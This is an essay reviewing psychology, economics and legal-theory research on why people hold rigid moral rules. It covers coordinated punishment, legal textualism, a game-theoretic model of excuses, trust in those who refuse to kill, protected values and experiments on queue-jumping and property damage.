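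A court meets the last two conditions fairly well. A judge can pass sentence without guessing whether another judge would do the same, and prison officers carry out the sentence even if they doubt the evidence. Laws therefore contain many thresholds. The US Environmental Protection Agency sues companies whose pollution exceeds a set level, and in California stealing goods worth more than $950 is generally grand theft. If a prosecutor and a shopkeeper value a stolen coat differently, the court decides what it was worth, so the $950 threshold can still be enforced.

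The model therefore gives no reason why a court couldn't apply a rule such as "never intentionally kill an innocent person unless this saves more than a thousand others". A crowd might be unable to enforce that exception, but a court could hear evidence about how many lives were at stake. Anyone who thinks the law should reject the exception needs a different argument, perhaps that the number is arbitrary or that killers would invent emergencies.

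Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people may carry intuitions from settings where they have to punish together into settings where they don't. This could explain why a rule with a number in it feels wrong even when a court could apply it. But the suggestion makes the theory harder to test, since it could account for a sharp line almost anywhere.

Courts also depend to some extent on other people. Medieval English jurors who thought the law of self-defence too harsh misstated the facts so that killings met its requirements, and a government can ignore an international court if other governments let it. The more a court relies on outsiders to back its rulings, the more its position resembles that of the two witnesses.

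### Do people care how much harm was done?

Sharp categories may be common simply because they are easier to notice and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part but doubt that it explains cases like Iwo Jima, where the stakes were high and officials had time to think. Their theory also predicts that people pay more attention to amounts when they act for themselves than when they punish on behalf of a group.

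Yoeli and colleagues first tested whether moral judgements depend on amounts. They gave 501 people in the United States and Canada five short stories, each with eleven versions. In one story, a government executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, while in the control version the rumours of executions proved false. Participants rated the government's response 1.38 units more wrong after one execution than after none, but each further execution changed the rating by less than 0.01. They also thought that other countries' failure to condemn the killings would make more killings likely, and they expected this effect to be about as strong after one execution as after ten.

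The other stories gave similar results. On average, participants thought a student who shoplifted something worth $20 deserved no more community service than one who took something worth $2. In a version of the trolley problem, a railway worker let a trolley kill a repairman rather than divert it into the worker's new car. The repairman had unknowingly swallowed a pill that would have killed him in one to ten years anyway, but the number of years made no measurable difference to the prison sentence participants thought fair.

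A small exception was a story about a country whose remote island came under attack, in which participants were slightly more willing to defend the island when more people lived there. Hoffman and colleagues think that countries go to war over territory of little value because a norm against seizing any land is easier to maintain than one against seizing only valuable land. They mention the Falklands War of 1982, in which about 900 people died over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

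These results are less impressive than they look, because each participant saw only one version of each story. Someone who reads that a government executed four people can't compare that with a version in which it executed one or ten. People can be just as insensitive to numbers when no punishment is involved. In an American survey of the early 1990s, three separate groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The first group considered 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

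A second experiment, with 578 people playing for money, came closer to testing the theory's prediction. One player had chosen between a fair die, which gave both players an equal chance of losing money, and an unfair die, which made the other player lose five times out of six. The other player stood to lose either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to punish a player who had made this choice against someone else. The rest were in the victim's position and could pay to leave the game. Among participants who faced an unfair player, the larger loss increased what they would pay to leave more than what they would pay to punish, by 0.35 standard deviations (*p* = .025).

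Punishers did respond to unfairness, so they were paying attention. But the victims had an obvious reason to care more about the size of the loss, since the money was theirs. The punishers also had nobody to coordinate with, so the result supports the theory only if they carried over habits from situations where punishers need others to join them. Yoeli and colleagues also tested whether punishers and victims differed more in their response to the size of the loss than in their response to unfairness. They detected no difference, but they had too few participants to expect to detect one.

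### Agreeing on the words

People who need to agree but cannot talk often choose whatever stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such a choice is called a focal point. Schelling later applied the idea to poison gas. Two enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, but "some gas" leaves them to guess how much, where and in what circumstances.

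*The defocalizing effect of international courts* describes how a rule can do the same for governments that want to cooperate, by narrowing the range of outcomes they bargain over. A rule's literal wording may also be a focal point, because people who disagree about what the rule is for may still agree on what it says.

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, a project with 5,794 participants in total. In a survey across 15 countries, people deciding whether someone had broken a rule tended to go by its wording more than its purpose. This tendency varied considerably between countries, depending on how much people let their moral opinion of the act affect their answer. Lawyers followed the wording more closely than other people did. In a separate experiment, pairs of participants who could not communicate kept closer to the literal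 meaning when they had an incentive to give matching answers. This experiment supports the coordination theory more directly than the stories about shoplifters and protesters do, because the experimenters varied the need to agree.

Legal theorists have argued about wording and purpose at least since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart thought some cases were clear from the words alone, since an ordinary car is obviously a vehicle. Fuller asked about a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. He thought nobody could tell whether the rule applied to it without considering the rule's purpose.

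Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, put questions of this kind to volunteers. One study used Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs, and told participants that the owner wanted to prevent nuisances to customers. Almost everyone (96%) thought a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90% thought the same of a dog quiet enough to pass for a teddy bear in its owner's bag. Only 27% thought a robot dog broke the rule, although participants expected it to bother customers much more than the quiet dog would. About half (48%) thought a guide dog broke the rule. Evidently many people read an exception into the rule for a dog that someone needs, but few do so for one that is merely harmless.

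Struchiner and colleagues ran a second study with four different rules. One rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. When an act broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, such as wearing brand-new shoes in the house, they estimated a 62% chance that a participant would see a violation. The estimated chance was 22% when an act broke the purpose but not the wording, such as walking in with muddy bare feet.

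This preference for the wording depended on the questions participants were asked. In another experiment, when participants were not asked whether the person was to blame, they rated the two kinds of act about equally as violations (3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale). When they also had to judge blame, they rated the new shoes as more of a violation than the muddy feet, by 4.58 to 3.45. Asking about blame seems to have led people to treat breaking a rule as separate from doing wrong. People therefore become more literal about rules when something prompts them to separate the rule from their moral opinions, and a need to agree with strangers may be one such prompt.

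People arguing over a legal text often don't want to agree, which is a difficulty for this account. A tenant and a landlord may each gain a lot if the court adopts their reading of the lease. The legal philosopher Bruno Celano argued that lawyers fix the meaning of legal language through struggle rather than through the coordination found in ordinary conversation. Ubertone (2026), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, analyses this struggle as a "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which both players would rather match than not, but each prefers a different way of matching. The literal meaning can still be a focal point in such a game, but a player who dislikes it has a reason to push for another meaning.

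### Choosing sides in a quarrel

In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban treat morality as mainly a way for bystanders to coordinate when they take sides in a fight. Suppose two men in a village quarrel over a field and their neighbours have to take sides. If everyone backs the stronger man, the fight ends quickly, but he can then take any field he likes. If everyone backs his own friends, the village may divide into two equal camps, and the fight will be long and damaging. They propose that moral rules offer a third strategy, siding against whoever did something wrong. If the village has a rule against moving boundary stones and one of the men moved one, everyone can turn against him, and his friends have a reason to desert him before they end up on the losing side.

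The theory would explain why people condemn certain acts even when the results are good. Bystanders can usually agree that a surgeon cut out a healthy man's organs, but they may never agree on whether this was for the best, particularly if some of them are related to the man and others to the five patients his organs saved. It would also explain why people expect moral rules to apply to everyone, since a rule that let each person excuse his own friends would divide the village again.

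One objection is that the theory explains why bystanders need a rule but does little to explain which one they adopt. A rule against whistling after dark would work as well as a rule against murder for picking a loser, provided that everyone knew it and could tell who had broken it. In practice people condemn murder far more, and most would say they do so because of what it does to the victim. A defender of the theory can reply that people have some influence over which rules their group adopts, and nearly everyone gains from a ban on murder. That reply is sensible, but it means that the rule's content comes from people's interest in staying alive, and the need to take the same side explains only why the rule has a sharp line.

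## Why refuse an excuse that may be true?

A judge who decides a case alone does not have to worry about whether others will join in the punishment, but may still want a rule without exceptions. In an English case reported in 1971, homeless families had moved into empty houses owned by the London borough of Southwark and argued that they had no choice. Lord Denning ruled for the council. He said that accepting necessity as a defence "would open a door which no man could shut", because people who imagined or invented a need would use it as well as people in desperate need.

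*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and models the same worry mathematically. In the model, each observer decides independently whether to trust someone who has let others down, without knowing whether that person's excuse is true. Unlike the game with two witnesses, the model doesn't depend on people punishing together.

### Two roommates and a dirty kitchen

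In the paper's example, Alice and Bob share a home and must divide the chores. They could agree that each will clean when able to, so Alice wouldn't have to scrub the bathroom when she is ill. But if Bob finds the kitchen in a mess and Alice says she is overwhelmed with work, he can't tell whether she really is. Alice knows this, so she has a reason to exaggerate her workload when she merely feels lazy. Suppose they agree instead that Alice cleans on Sundays and Bob on Thursdays. A dirty kitchen on Sunday night now shows that Alice has broken the agreement, however busy she was. The drawback is that she will sometimes have to clean with a fever.

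The model has two kinds of player. "Signalers" are long-term members of a community who build reputations. "Choosers" each appear once and decide whether to trust a particular signaler. Signalers differ in patience, which is represented by a number δ between 0 and 1. A signaler with a δ of 0.25 values a benefit in the next round a quarter as much as the same benefit now. Choosers can't see a signaler's patience, but it matters to them because only patient signalers will repay trust for the sake of later dealings.

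Each signaler first gets one chance to help the community. Helping normally costs her γ = 0.5 and gives the others a benefit of β = 0.75. But there is a 20% chance that she faces a hardship, such as an illness, which raises the cost to γ<sub>H</sub> = 2. The community therefore does best if people help in normal times but not in hardship.

Choosers see whether a signaler helped, but they have only imperfect evidence about her circumstances. A signaler with a real hardship always appears to have one, and a signaler who just didn't bother to help also appears to have one with probability ε, which is 0.3 in the calculations below.

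She then meets a new chooser in every round. If the chooser trusts her, he loses *c* = 1 and she gains *b* = 2. She can reciprocate by giving up 1 so that he gains 2, or cheat by keeping what she has. If she cheats, all later choosers find out and refuse to trust her. A chooser gains on average by trusting a group if at least half of its members will reciprocate.

The model allows two norms under which people cooperate. Under the flexible norm, choosers trust people who helped or who appear to have had a good excuse. Under the rigid norm, they trust only people who helped. Lie-Panis and colleagues prove in their supplement that, if players don't randomise, every equilibrium in which anybody helps leads to the same behaviour as one of these two.

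### Who needs a strict rule?

Consider a fairly impatient signaler in normal times, who intends to cheat the first chooser who trusts her. Under the rigid norm, refusing to help saves her 0.5 now but loses her a gain of 2 in the next round, which is worth 2δ to her today. She will help if 2δ is at least 0.5, so she needs a δ of at least 0.25. Under the flexible norm, a false excuse works 30% of the time, so refusing to help costs her only 70% of that later gain. She now needs a δ of at least

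γ/((1 − ε)*b*) = 0.5/(0.7 × 2) ≈ 0.36.

In the model, people with a δ between 0.25 and 0.36 help if nobody will accept an excuse, and otherwise try a false one. The easier it is to fake hardship, the more of these opportunists there are. If false excuses worked half the time, the upper threshold would rise from 0.36 to 0.5.

| | Patience needed under the flexible norm | Patience needed under the rigid norm |
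|---|---|---|
| **To help in normal times** | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| **To help in hardship** | Nobody helps | 0.67 |
| **To repay trust** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rigid norm makes opportunists help, but they still cheat when someone trusts them, because repaying trust requires a δ of 0.5.

The rigid norm also makes the most patient people help when they shouldn't. Each contribution in hardship takes 2 from the contributor and produces 0.75, a loss of 1.25. Each extra contribution in normal times yields a gain of only 0.25, so the norm must bring about five of these to offset one contribution in hardship.

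### When the flexible norm breaks down

A toy example shows why a community might adopt the rigid norm anyway. A town has 1,000 signalers whose patience is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the flexible norm, the 200 who face hardship all stay at home. Of the other 800, about 36% also refuse to help, and 86 of these get away with a false excuse. That makes 286 people with an apparently good excuse, but only 100 of them, half of those with a real hardship, are patient enough to repay trust. A chooser who trusts people with excuses is therefore repaid 35% of the time, which is too little to sustain the flexible norm. Without the 86 impostors, he would be repaid exactly half the time, which would be just enough.

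The rigid norm survives in this town. In normal times 600 people help, and another 67 help despite hardship. About 70% of these helpers will repay trust, so choosers are right to trust them. Among people with an apparently good excuse, the share who would repay is now only 17%, partly because the most patient people in hardship have helped anyway.

This leaves 33 people who are patient enough to repay trust but didn't help because they were really ill or in trouble, and nobody ever trusts them again. The paper's estimates of the losses from rigidity leave this one out because they cover only the first stage, when people decide whether to help.

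A more patient town can be more lenient. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people would repay trust and only 100 would refuse to help in normal times. The flexible norm then produces 200 real excuses and 24 false ones. Of the 224 people who give an excuse, 140 would repay trust, so trusting them is worthwhile and the norm lasts.

Lie-Panis and colleagues find the same pattern when patience follows a bell curve. When people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, only the flexible norm can survive. As people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake, the flexible norm fails and the rigid one replaces it. If people are impatient enough, choosers can't trust even those who helped, and cooperation collapses under either norm.

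In between, both norms are possible. With the paper's parameters, switching to the rigid one loses between 33% and 71% of the community's maximum possible gain from the first stage. The model predicts which norms can last but not which one a community will end up with, so a town could be stuck with the rigid norm even though it could manage with the flexible one.

Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe versions of the rigid norm in which choosers never again trust a person who has failed to help, even if she later repays someone. That person then has no reason to repay anyone, so the choosers are right not to trust her. The rigid norm can therefore survive in some communities where people are patient enough that accepting excuses would otherwise be the better policy.

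The model is about duties to help, but the same reasoning could apply to killing. Nearly everyone accepts self-defence as an excuse, even though a killer's excuse is often hard to check because the person best placed to contradict it is dead. A possible explanation from the model is that hardly anybody, however patient, would obey a rule if obeying it meant dying, so breaking it reveals little about a person's character. An observer who rejected the excuse would turn away many people as reliable as anyone else.

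Lie-Panis and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. In the model, the chance to help comes only once, whereas Alice and Bob have to clean every week. Bob could therefore forgive one missed Sunday and become suspicious after the fourth, an option the model's choosers don't have.

### Strangers, invisible illnesses and tight societies

The theory predicts that people will accept an excuse more readily if it is easy to check. Lie-Panis and colleagues point out that passengers give up their seats much more often to women in late pregnancy than to women in early pregnancy, who may need a seat just as much but don't look pregnant. Similarly, a broken leg should excuse someone from more duties than stress does. The theory also predicts that better evidence will make people more lenient. London's transport authority gives out "Baby on board!" badges, which let a woman in early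 pregnancy ask for a seat without persuading anyone that she is pregnant.

We would also expect people to apply rules more strictly to those they consider unreliable. This could be why adults teach young children simple bans and leave the exceptions for later. It might explain why voters who think welfare claimants are lazy rather than unlucky tend to favour strict conditions for benefits.

A third prediction is that strangers will rely on rigid rules more than friends and relatives do, because they have less to lose from falling out. Moore, Lewis and colleagues (2023) found in *Benevolent friends and high integrity leaders* that what people value in a partner changes with the relationship, which provides some indirect support. But a leader isn't a stranger, and people can want a leader with integrity without wanting one who rejects excuses.

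The most ambitious prediction concerns whole societies. In 2011 the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues published a comparison of 33 countries. They called a country "tight" if it had many strong norms and little tolerance for people who broke them, and "loose" if it didn't. Pakistan and Singapore were among the tighter countries, and Brazil and the Netherlands among the looser ones. Tighter countries tend to have faced more threats such as disease, natural disasters, scarcity and war.

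The usual explanation is that groups in danger need more coordination. Lie-Panis and colleagues add that danger makes the future less certain, so people have less reason to invest in a good reputation. Others realise this and trust excuses less.

None of this tests the model. The paper reports no new data, and its examples are patterns that other researchers had already noticed or that seem familiar from daily life. Tight societies are particularly weak evidence, because both explanations predict them. Tightness also isn't quite the same as rigidity. A society could be strict about queue-jumping and still let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front. A better test would give people the same excuse from the same person and vary only how easily they could check it.

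### Do people trust someone who refuses to kill?

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people trust those who follow strict rules. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five workers from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read about somebody who approved of pushing him because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", or somebody who objected because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". They could then send that person money, which the experimenters would multiply, and the recipient could choose how much to return.

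In a game played for real money, 144 participants sent an average of 59% of their money to the person who objected to pushing and 40% to the person who approved of it. When asked which of the two they would rather play with, 74% chose the objector.

The gap was smaller but still there, at 67% to 56%, when Everett and colleagues tried a version in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the stranger. Dislike of a person willing to shove someone to his death therefore doesn't seem to explain all of it. A preference for people who agreed with them doesn't seem to explain it either. Most participants opposed pushing the stranger, but the minority who approved didn't favour a partner who shared their view, and in one study they expected the objector to return more money.

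The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's replication database lists one replication of this research, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017, and classifies it as successful. Later work suggests the finding is less general than it first appeared.

The preference depends on the dilemma. In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) reports that refusing to divert the trolley doesn't make a person seem more trustworthy.

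Another dilemma reversed the preference. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) describes a story from the original research in which a wounded soldier, about to fall into enemy hands, asks his comrades to kill him so that he won't be tortured. Participants put more trust in someone who would kill him than in someone who would leave him behind. If they had wanted a partner who would never break the rule against killing, they would have chosen the other one. David Pizarro, one of the original researchers, said in a Cornell press release on Newswise that people like rule-keepers because the rules stress respect for what others want, not because rule-keepers are "sticklers for the letter of the law". On that reading, the footbridge results are weaker evidence for rigidity than they appear, since respecting someone's wishes can mean breaking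 the rule.

Bostyn and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, which gave new support to the idea that people trust those who agree with them. Their 930 participants read about a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room full of patients, and the ventilation system can only divert it into a room with one soldier. The scenario had 32 versions, which varied details such as whether the gas was lethal and how many patients there were. Participants then learned what a partner would do and decided how many of their 10 credits to entrust to him. Those who would sacrifice the soldier entrusted about 2.7 credits more to a partner who agreed than to one who didn't, while those who wouldn't sacrifice him entrusted about 1.5 credits more to a partner who also refused. Most participants favoured the sacrifice, so on average they entrusted more to partners who were willing to make it.

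The details of the dilemma mattered much less than whether the partner agreed. A smaller pilot study by the same team found that agreement mattered in the footbridge dilemma too, which conflicts with the 2016 results. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that researchers dismissed the effect of agreement too early because they mostly used dilemmas in which the majority opposed the sacrifice. Refusing to kill may still earn some trust of its own, but probably less than the early experiments implied.

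### Are the refusers really more trustworthy?

If refusing to sacrifice someone signals good character, people who refuse should behave better. Capraro and colleagues tested this with the trapdoor dilemma and a trust game for 20 cents. Participants entrusted their money to refusers more often than to people who approved of the sacrifice (69% against 58%), but refusers returned 33% of what they received and the others 34%. In a second study, participants guessed how much each kind of person would give to a stranger who could do nothing in return. They expected refusers to give more (30% against 24%), but refusers gave 22% and the others 24%.

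Only 72 people in the first study decided how much to return, so it could have missed a modest difference. Capraro and colleagues mention another team's finding that refusers were more cooperative in a hypothetical group game. Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that people trust refusers because experience has taught them to.

These results are less of a problem for the model of Lie-Panis and colleagues, in which helping is evidence of trustworthiness because it requires a sacrifice. Condemning an imaginary killing on a survey requires none, so untrustworthy people can do it as easily as anyone else. A fairer test would look at people who had made a real sacrifice to keep a rule.

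### Is it predictability that people want?

A partner who never breaks a rule is easier to plan around than one who weighs each case. *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reported four studies with 1,457 Americans and 81 people from a traditional society in Papua. Participants considered someone who sacrificed one person for the greater good less predictable and less moral than someone who did nothing while five people died. According to the abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021), this preference disappeared when the researchers made the sacrificer's actions seem more predictable. The abstract also reports that the effects remained after accounting for people's liking for those similar to themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of agreement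 in the hospital experiment.

Predictability can't be all that people want, since a man who robs everyone he meets is predictable. Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021) sensibly limits the conclusion to a narrow range of options. There is also some doubt about what participants meant by "predictable". Turpin said in PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* that it could mean consistent, reliable or easy to understand. If participants took it to mean "reliable", it isn't surprising that they also thought predictable people made better partners.

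In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people like deontology or trustworthiness. Crockett replied that people can't see inside one another's heads, so they infer trustworthiness from the judgements others make. On this account, a strict rule substitutes for better information, and people should care less about it once they know someone well.

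### Cooperating without looking

People sometimes object when a partner even considers the burden of cooperating. If someone asks a close friend for help in an emergency and the friend first asks how long it will take, the question can hurt even if the friend then agrees to help. *Cooperate Without Looking* (2015), by Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak, offers an explanation.

In each round of their game, one player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount he would gain by betraying his partner. He can open it before deciding whether to cooperate, or cooperate without opening it. His partner sees whether he looked and what he did, then decides whether to stay for another round.

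Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per round to each of them, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another if the partner stays. Cooperating for as long as the relationship lasts is worth 10 to him on average. The envelope has a 90% chance of containing 2 and a 10% chance of containing 30. If he looks, he will cooperate when he sees a 2 but betray her when he sees a 30. She loses 20 when he betrays her, so a partner who looks is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round to her, and she is better off leaving. If she leaves whenever he looks, the most he can get by looking is whatever is in the envelope, which averages 4.8. He therefore does better to leave it closed and cooperate, which is worth 10.

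This explains a kind of strictness that the model with excuses doesn't. Alice's rigid schedule makes no allowance for her reasons because Bob can't check them, whereas the envelope player ignores his reasons because his partner can see him considering them. The explanation works only if she can see this. Otherwise, someone who peeks in secret and looks loyal until the big temptation arrives will do better than an honest player.

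The model also fits some moral rules better than others. The envelope contains a private gain, so the model explains why people might avoid calculating what they would get from betraying a friend. A person on the footbridge who counts the five workers isn't seeking a private gain, but his friends may still worry that he would make the same calculation if one of them were in the large stranger's place.

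### Rigidity as a sign of loyalty

Loyalty to a particular person can conflict with concern for everyone. Everett (2018) points out in *The costs of being consequentialist* that consequentialism asks people to treat everyone's well-being as equally important and to accept some harmful sacrifices. A friend who gave everyone's well-being equal weight might miss a birthday to volunteer for a charity. Capraro and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer a friend or spouse who would put family first, but prefer a political leader who would choose the wider cause. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* similarly found that people associate refusing a harmful sacrifice with warmth and approving of one with competence.

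This complicates the prediction that friends can be flexible with each other. People probably forgive a friend for cancelling dinner much more readily than they would forgive a stranger, but they may be less forgiving if the friend admits to comparing them with other possible dinner companions. Friends could be flexible about particular duties while still being rigid about loyalty.

The cognitive scientist Antoine Marie has proposed that something similar happens in groups. A group in conflict with its neighbours needs members who won't change sides for a better offer, and a person who treats the group's values as negotiable might. Refusing to weigh those values against anything else shows commitment, so the group has a reason to choose rigid people as allies.

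The model of Lie-Panis and colleagues can accommodate this, because the benefit β doesn't affect which norms survive. Helping earns trust because it requires a sacrifice, so a painful initiation ceremony that benefits nobody would work the same way, though it would be more wasteful. Where both norms can survive, the loss from rigidity reported in the supplement is 0.11 to 0.31 per person when the act is useless, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 when it does some good.

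If the benefit doesn't matter, however, the need to show loyalty can't explain why a group is strict about one rule rather than another. It could explain a refusal to eat pork or salute a rival's flag as easily as a refusal to kill. Some criminal gangs require recruits to prove their loyalty by killing someone, and they don't accept excuses either.

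## Do people treat moral rules as absolute?

The theories in the last two sections explain why a community might gain from rules that allow no excuses, but they matter much less if hardly anyone holds such rules. Psychologists have often found people who say that nothing could justify a certain act, but they have also found that some of these people change their answer after a little thought, and that people quite readily make exceptions to ordinary rules about queues and property.

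### Things people say they would never trade

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. Someone with a protected value for ancient forests says that no benefit could justify cutting one down. Baron and Spranca proposed that such values come from rules about what a person may do, and that people who hold them care about whether they take part in a wrong as well as about its results. For example, people who want to protect forests tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the company nor the forests.

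People with protected values also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. Lim and Baron suggest that these people think in terms of general rules, such as "do not kill" or "do not harm the environment". Such rules don't specify amounts. But this indifference to quantity may depend on how preferences are measured. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, found it with one measure but not with another.

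Protected values are common, at least in surveys. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read 50 students a list of 13 acts and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, the students said 57% of the acts would be unacceptable however great the benefits.

### Refusing the safer option

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept a rate as high as 9 in 10,000.

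Most participants in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) would accept a vaccine only if its death rate was well below the flu's 10 in 10,000. Their limit averaged about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, leaving the child exposed to the deadlier flu.

Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm from acting. Another study used a story about a tennis player, John, who could beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl were ill. John knew that Lendl was allergic to cayenne pepper and planned to recommend a salad dressing that contained it. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse if he recommended the dressing than if he kept quiet while Lendl chose it himself, and none thought keeping quiet was worse.

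The parents who would accept no risk seem to have followed something like an absolute rule against causing a child's death. The others weighed deaths from the vaccine against deaths from the flu, but gave the vaccine deaths more weight. In Rawling's sum, a parent with a limit of 5 counts a vaccine death about twice as heavily as a flu death, which is a fairly weak constraint. Reluctance to vaccinate also fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, even though a strict ban on causing death would have applied equally to those children.

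Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether reluctance to vaccinate shows a general preference for inaction, or a bias. But Baron and Ritov cite evidence that mothers who showed the bias in their answers tended to be more resistant to a real childhood vaccine, which suggests that people's answers have some connection with their behaviour.

If protected values are rules against doing certain things, people who hold them should show more omission bias than other people. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with a protected value for forests did, being less willing to destroy one forest to save others. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found the opposite with different environmental choices. Their participants with protected values preferred to act, and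 were more likely to feel a duty to act than a ban on acting. Someone who regards a forest as priceless may conclude that nobody should ever cut it down, or that somebody must save it by any means, and the second rule could require breaking the first.

### What happens when someone asks for an exception?

Baron and Leshner suspected that people make absolute statements because they haven't looked for counterexamples, much as they might agree that all apples are red. After the students had ruled out some of the 13 acts, the interviewer asked them to think of benefits that would make those acts acceptable. The table shows five of the acts.

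| Act | Students who ruled it out | Share of those who then thought of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A company dumping its rubbish in a river | 90% | 40% |
| Building a water system with pipes that contain lead | 88% | 39% |
| Doctors taking dying patients' organs without consent | 64% | 59% |
| Cutting down an old-growth forest | 58% | 69% |
| Eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins | 28% | 79% |

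Students often kept the rule even after they thought of an exception. On average, only 23% of the exceptions led them to change their original answer. Some students may have thought the exception was too far-fetched to matter, or may have been reluctant to contradict themselves in front of an interviewer.

A later online experiment gave clearer results. Participants considered eight acts, and some had to look for exceptions to only four of them. The share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for those four acts but hardly changed for the others (46% before and 47% after). Participants evidently didn't look for exceptions to the other four on their own.

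Most of the exceptions were trades of like for like, such as sacrificing one species to save several. Somebody who accepts such a trade may still refuse to sell a species for any amount of money. But they no longer hold a constraint, which would forbid the first trade too. (Baron and Leshner note that earlier questions about such trades may have put the idea into people's heads.)

People were also fairly relaxed about conflicts between protected values. In another experiment, participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. Even when they had called both programmes protected, they thought in 66% of cases that it wouldn't be immoral to cut either one. An absolute rule is easier to hold if one assumes that it will never clash with another, and in 23% of cases participants said that such choices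 could always be avoided, compared with 12% for programmes they hadn't called protected.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems a little too dismissive. The instructions hinted that some of the answers might be mistaken, which would encourage people to back down, yet a third of the challenged answers stayed absolute. In a separate survey that offered a range of qualified answers, participants said in 38% of cases that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. Most of the acts also had nothing to do with killing, and people may be less stubborn about protecting forests than about protecting human lives.

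### Jumping a queue and painting a neighbour's house

Everyday rules give people more practice with exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people about 25 reasons for skipping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. One customer only wanted a sandwich, another had dropped his spoon and needed a new one, and a third was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

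Participants' approval of cutting in line varied by degrees from one reason to the next, and it was most closely related to what they thought would happen if everyone in that situation skipped the queue. Awad and colleagues treat imagining this outcome as a way of testing for agreement, because people can presumably accept an exception that would do little harm if everybody used it. Neither of two possible rules fitted the answers. A strict rule against cutting in line would have ruled out every reason. A slightly better rule, that people may go to the front if they don't want what everyone else is queuing for, would have let the man with the missing spoon go ahead but not the diabetic.

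The result is not decisive. Each participant could answer only yes or no, so the degrees of approval come from adding up different people's answers. The same pattern could appear if every participant followed a strict rule but they disagreed about which one. People may also understand the rule as already including the exceptions, in which case those who let the diabetic through would not think they were breaking it.

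In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid ready-made exceptions by inventing a situation nobody had met. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the mailbox blue, pouring bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and each participant saw one offer and ten kinds of damage. A final group read that the stranger would kill Hank's son if Hank refused.

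About 60% of the participants who read about money said every act was wrong, even painting a mailbox for $1 million. The rest were more willing to approve when the offer was larger and the damage smaller. That pattern would be expected whether they were asking if the neighbour would agree to the deal for a share of the money or simply comparing costs and benefits, so Levine and colleagues ran another study to separate the two explanations.

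In the new version, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, whom he had picked at random from the phone book and couldn't contact in time. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone had painted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42.3% thought Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, while 41.7% thought he should refuse. Only 1.8% wanted him to accept and give money to charity, although this would probably have done the most good. Nobody thought he should pay only Carol. In a later study, 582 people were more likely to favour painting a neighbour's house and sharing the money if they read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree.

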